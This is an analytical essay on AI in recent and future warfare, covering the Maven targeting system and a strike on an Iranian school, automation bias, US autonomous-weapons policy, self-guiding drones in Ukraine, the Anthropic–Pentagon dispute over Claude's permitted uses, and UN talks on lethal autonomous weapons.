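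Bloomberg's September investigation attributed the school strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the cuts affected staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. Both headlines go further than the reported findings, which list AI as one of several causes.

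O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That is compatible with over-reliance on AI, because software can handle a false record as its makers intended while its users wrongly assume that someone has checked the record. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November Palantir was stressing civilian protection in its sales pitch.

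The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded its findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the building or carried over an old entry, or whether anyone looked at a recent photograph before approving the strike.

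American forces have made similar mistakes without this software. Crootof (2026), writing in Lawfare, recalls two strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. So Minab is hard to treat as a new kind of event in war, though AI may have made it more likely.

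### Did a person decide?

If Cooper is right, a human approved the strike on the school, which meets the low standard of Mattis's garage door. It is harder to say whether that person really decided anything, and there are two well-developed lines of argument about how AI affects such decisions.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a tool that makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as what a blurred shape in a photograph is. A decision also needs data to predict from, and judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. As prediction becomes easier, people should use more of it and need more good data and human judgement to go with it, making both more valuable, just as cheap printers increase the demand for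 ink.

Suppose a building is either a barracks, with probability *p*, or a school. Let *B* be the benefit of hitting a barracks and *H* the harm of hitting a school. A strike is worthwhile on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that *p* must be greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). A commander who considers the harm 99 times as large as the benefit needs to be more than 99 per cent sure that the building is a barracks. Software can estimate *p*, but a person has to judge how bad it is to kill children, because satellite photographs can't show that. The estimate of *p* is also only as good as the data. If the records predate the school, the software can give a high probability that the building is a barracks when it is now a school.

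Goldfarb and Lindsay warned about what they called "premature automation," in which an army gives a machine a clear task but poor data. On the reported facts, Minab looks a lot like a case of it.

The opposing argument is that speed stops approval from being a real check. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House told Harding that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. If a system is right nine times out of ten, an officer who approves everything will usually be right, will finish sooner than a careful colleague and may never hear about the mistakes. Israel's Lavender system, which identified suspected militants in Gaza, reportedly had an error rate of about 10 per cent, and officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, another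 think tank, expected the Americans to take longer.

Shanahan worries more about commanders than about software. In his experience, the prepared list of targets runs down about two weeks into any war, and commanders start asking for more. He used to say automation would give analysts more time to review their work, but he is no longer sure because the pressure to do more is so intense. He worries about "rubber-stamping".

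These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Goldfarb and Lindsay show that judgement becomes more valuable, but an army can need more of it and still spend less on it. If Bloomberg's account is right, the Pentagon cut the staff who protect civilians while acquiring software that lets it strike faster, which is roughly the opposite of what their argument implies it should do. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who founded CNA's centre on autonomy and AI, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that simply copies the existing process can speed up such errors. Lewis also said that militaries don't get tools for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

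No good public measure exists of how serious automation bias was in Iran. Feldstein did not know the error rate there and thought it was classified or had never been calculated. Shanahan wanted the military to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether Maven's users caught more mistakes than they let through, or whether older methods would have killed fewer civilians.

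The Iran war still fairly clearly meets the condition that a person takes some deciding action. People chose to attack Iran, set the pace, decided how many analysts to employ and approved the targets. If commanders did bypass warnings about old data, that was also a human decision, and a terrible one. Each approval may have involved much less thought, however. At the Air Force's stated goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which Arquilla cites, approvals would average less than four seconds each. A person could not read the description of a target in that time, and it would be hard to call the approval a decision.

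### A faster campaign without a victory

Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, thinks the whole approach failed. He argues that strategic air power again did not defeat its enemy, even with AI's help, and he blames many of the campaign's mistakes on the Air Force's obsession with tempo. Events since he wrote in August have mostly supported him. In late November Iran, led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

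The war's result counts against the idea that seeing and striking faster removes chance from war, though it is not a clean test of AI. Bombing campaigns disappointed their planners long before AI, and nobody knows how this one would have gone without Maven. Iran largely gave up the conventional fight, which Shanahan thinks it knew it would lose, and sent thousands of cheap drones against American bases and the Gulf's oil and gas industry. As far as he could tell, these drones had no AI. Work had expected learning machines to give more commanders *coup d'œil*. American commanders may well have had a better view of their targets than any before them, but the war still did not go as they expected.

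The war also kept its political purpose, even though the bombing served that purpose badly. President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals by June, according to *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026). Maven could rank targets by military importance, but it could not determine which strikes, if any, would make Iran's government give in. Shanahan questioned the purpose of hitting 1,000 targets a day when the right ten might be enough. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

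The war also remained subject to political pressure. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the conflict had probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterm elections on 3 November. Mattis had feared a war on automatic pilot, with everyone a spectator, but Americans could still respond to this one by voting.

Three weeks later Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council that rapid technological advances "are changing the nature of warfare". He was talking about escalation, miscalculation and civilian deaths, which were all familiar features of war in Clausewitz's time.

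## Weapons that pick targets without an operator

The Maven Smart System recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. On the plane in 2018, Mattis was more worried about machines that are "somewhat just released". Navies have had such weapons for decades. A ship's Phalanx gun, for example, can track and shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor selecting it, but few people think the Phalanx changed the nature of war. Attack drones that search for vehicles and people on their own would be much closer to what Mattis had in mind, and the war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to build them.

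### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself to them.

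Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator describes the target. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular column of enemy tanks, but not if the operator specifies any tank of a certain model, because the weapon then has to select which tanks to hit. Under Work's rule, people would give a weapon a short list of preset targets. That weapon would be semi-autonomous as long as the list named particular targets.

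The directive mainly requires both kinds of weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the situation and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it or approve each attack. This requires more judgement than opening Mattis's garage door, which anyone could do without knowing what was outside. However, the person may make that judgement well before the weapon kills anyone.

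An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more instructions. The Pentagon has to test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second round of approval before troops can use them.

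The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, including ones that kill people. Some, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles, do not need the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for others in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyberweapons or mines. Mines count against the view that a weapon without an operator must change war's nature. A mine can lie in place for years and then blow up whoever steps on it, and soldiers faced mines long before AI.

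The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, it added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to help with the process, but no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official as saying that not all autonomous weapons will use AI, though AI's role will probably grow.

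Another revision may already have replaced that text. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is still the safest guide to American policy in December 2026.

CSIS wants the new definition to cover the whole chain of software from sensor to strike, which could bring systems like Maven under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse them.

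Better definitions will not help much if programmes ignore the rules. An October report by a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

A typical Ukrainian attack drone is a small aircraft with a camera. Its pilot sits several kilometres away, watches the video and steers by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out the pilot's signal with noise on the same frequencies. A radio signal weakens with roughly the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, the jammer is 100 metres from it and both transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal arrives about 10,000 times stronger. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal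 as the drone descends. Pilots therefore tend to lose control in the last few hundred metres, when they need it most.

One solution is to let the drone finish the attack itself. The pilot finds and marks a target while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks that part of the video from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. The American directive does not bind Ukraine, but under its definitions this drone is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. The software may start tracking a different vehicle by mistake, but this is a malfunction rather than a decision to attack something else.

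Another solution to jamming needs no AI. Both sides fly drones that trail a long, thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands and is unaffected by radio jammers. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to use self-guiding drones, but they have alternatives.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that self-guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It was still rare in 2024, when, by her figures, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enabled drones and made nearly two million drones of all kinds. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits.

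In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, puts Ukraine's drone output in 2026 at eight million a year. Auterion's kits would equip less than 1 per cent of those. Other companies make similar equipment, so the total share of drones equipped this way is higher, but it is unclear by how much.

### Has a machine chosen its own target?

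The best-known report of a drone hunting people by itself comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were among the weapons that pursued retreating fighters there in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not show that they were doing so at the time or that they had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks.

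A similar claim came from Ukraine in October 2023, when the company behind the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had carried out attacks on its own, on a small scale. The evidence was the company's own statement, and the company had a commercial interest in making it.

Good evidence would be hard to get. The wreck of a drone looks much the same whether a pilot or software chose the target, and the army that launched it has good reason to keep the software's records secret. Attacks in which software chose the target have probably happened, but neither of these cases is well documented.

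### Replicator and its successors

The United States wanted large numbers of autonomous machines, mainly for a possible war with China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who had approved the revised directive, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Many of these would navigate by themselves but not necessarily choose their own targets. Still, Bajak (2023) wrote in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme could force the Pentagon to decide sooner which machines might kill without an operator.

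Replicator reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, not thousands. The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and has since reorganised it again. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that by early July 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed weapons. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the department was setting deadlines for the command.

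### Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth also wanted fewer restrictions on the AI that the Pentagon buys, which led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

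Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and did not object to them in principle, but he said the best current models were not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon's main reason was that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would hold "any veto power". Emil Michael, an under secretary, later said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

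Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February, and Amodei refused publicly the day before. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced he was naming the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems. The attack on Iran began the next day.

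The Pentagon has a good case on the question of command. A general should not have to phone a company in the middle of a battle, and the department can choose another supplier. Its case on sabotage is much weaker. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

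On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished it for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, judging a designation under a different law, sided with the Pentagon two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

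Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case.

So far this has been a dispute about what the Pentagon might do. In April the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the department was using Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon.

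Like Maven's first programs, Claude improves only when its makers supply a new version, so it is also not the quickly adapting machine that Mattis described. Under Directive 3000.09, a substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review. That process would be very hard to apply to a weapon that kept rewriting its own software in combat.

### Talks in Geneva

Lawmakers and diplomats have started working on their own rules. A US Senate panel had approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

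After five days of UN talks in Geneva, 128 states agreed on 21 November to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a legally binding ban. Opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the deal, which does not settle whether any future rules will be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) writes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028.

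International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Any ban would need one, and the war in Ukraine shows why agreeing on it is difficult. A definition that included drones that home in on a target the pilot has marked would require Ukraine and Russia to give up weapons they already use. A narrower definition would let an army keep those drones and later add software that searches for targets.

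### Who is afraid

Mattis's first condition was that human qualities such as fear still shape the fighting. Drones shift much of the fear from the soldiers who send them to the people they target. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region to spread terror, killing almost 150. Drone pilots also have reason to be afraid, because each side hunts the other's crews.

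People steered the drones over Kherson by live video, so these attacks are not direct evidence about autonomous weapons. But a civilian in the street can't tell whether a person or a program is steering a drone, and has no reason to be less afraid of a program.

Fear can still end a fight in which one side sends only machines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. If that is right, the Russians surrendered with no Ukrainian soldier in front of them. But Ukrainians were watching through the cameras and could stop shooting. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender by itself, and soldiers who doubt that it can do so have less reason to give up. Such weapons could therefore frighten soldiers just as much, but make their fear less likely to end the fighting.

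### Lacey's last order

Lacey's essay, published in August 2026, describes a war in which people would have almost no say after the first shot. Officers often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. Lacey expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every mental task at least as well as people, to shorten this cycle to microseconds. If both sides have it, he argues, the side that pauses to let a person intervene will lose.

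A commander would therefore have to write down beforehand what the machines should achieve and what they must not do. Officers call such a statement the commander's intent. Lacey imagines one that would be the commander's only order to the machines. It would run to tens of thousands of pages, and officers and AI would develop it together in thousands of simulations.

Suppose a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 attacking the first. A command program could give some of the remaining 9,000 a new task that fits the intent. A higher-level program could bring in drones from elsewhere, or even abandon the Taiwan Strait for a better opportunity.

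Some of this is already visible on a small scale. Lacey writes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that one person could control 110 drones 97 per cent of the time. Mattis argued in 2018 that an "unmanned" aircraft needs more people than an ordinary one, but that is becoming less true.

Lacey expects people to remain part of war. He thinks a person must decide to start one, although defences would have to respond without permission if the enemy struck first. If both sides ran out of drones and missiles before either gave in, soldiers would still have to take and hold ground. He warns that the machines would have no morals beyond what officers had written into the intent.

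He is probably right about cyber defence and missile defence, where Work also thought machines might act alone. Elsewhere the machines need time to travel. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour would take almost 40 minutes to cross it. Nobody could direct thousands of drones individually in that time, but a president could call them all back. Having that option would not slow the attack unless someone used it. Jamming might block the order, just as it blocks drone pilots' signals in Ukraine.

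Speed may also matter less to the outcome of a war than Lacey thinks. He cites the strikes on Iran as a sign of what AI can already do, but those strikes did not make Iran give in.

A last order is also a poor way to run a war for political ends, because it rules out the continuous adjustment that Clausewitz wanted from policy. Enemies make offers that nobody foresaw. If China proposed a ceasefire on the first day, the plan's tens of thousands of pages would probably not include its terms. Lacey would have staff update the plan as weapons and enemies change, but under his proposal the commander gives no further orders once the war begins.

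A person would still take the deciding action in this war, but would make every decision before the fighting began. That makes it hard to answer Mattis's later question of how anyone could stop a war without fear. Lacey sees an advantage in AI systems not suffering "a sudden loss of will or confidence", but many wars have ended because one side suffered such a loss.
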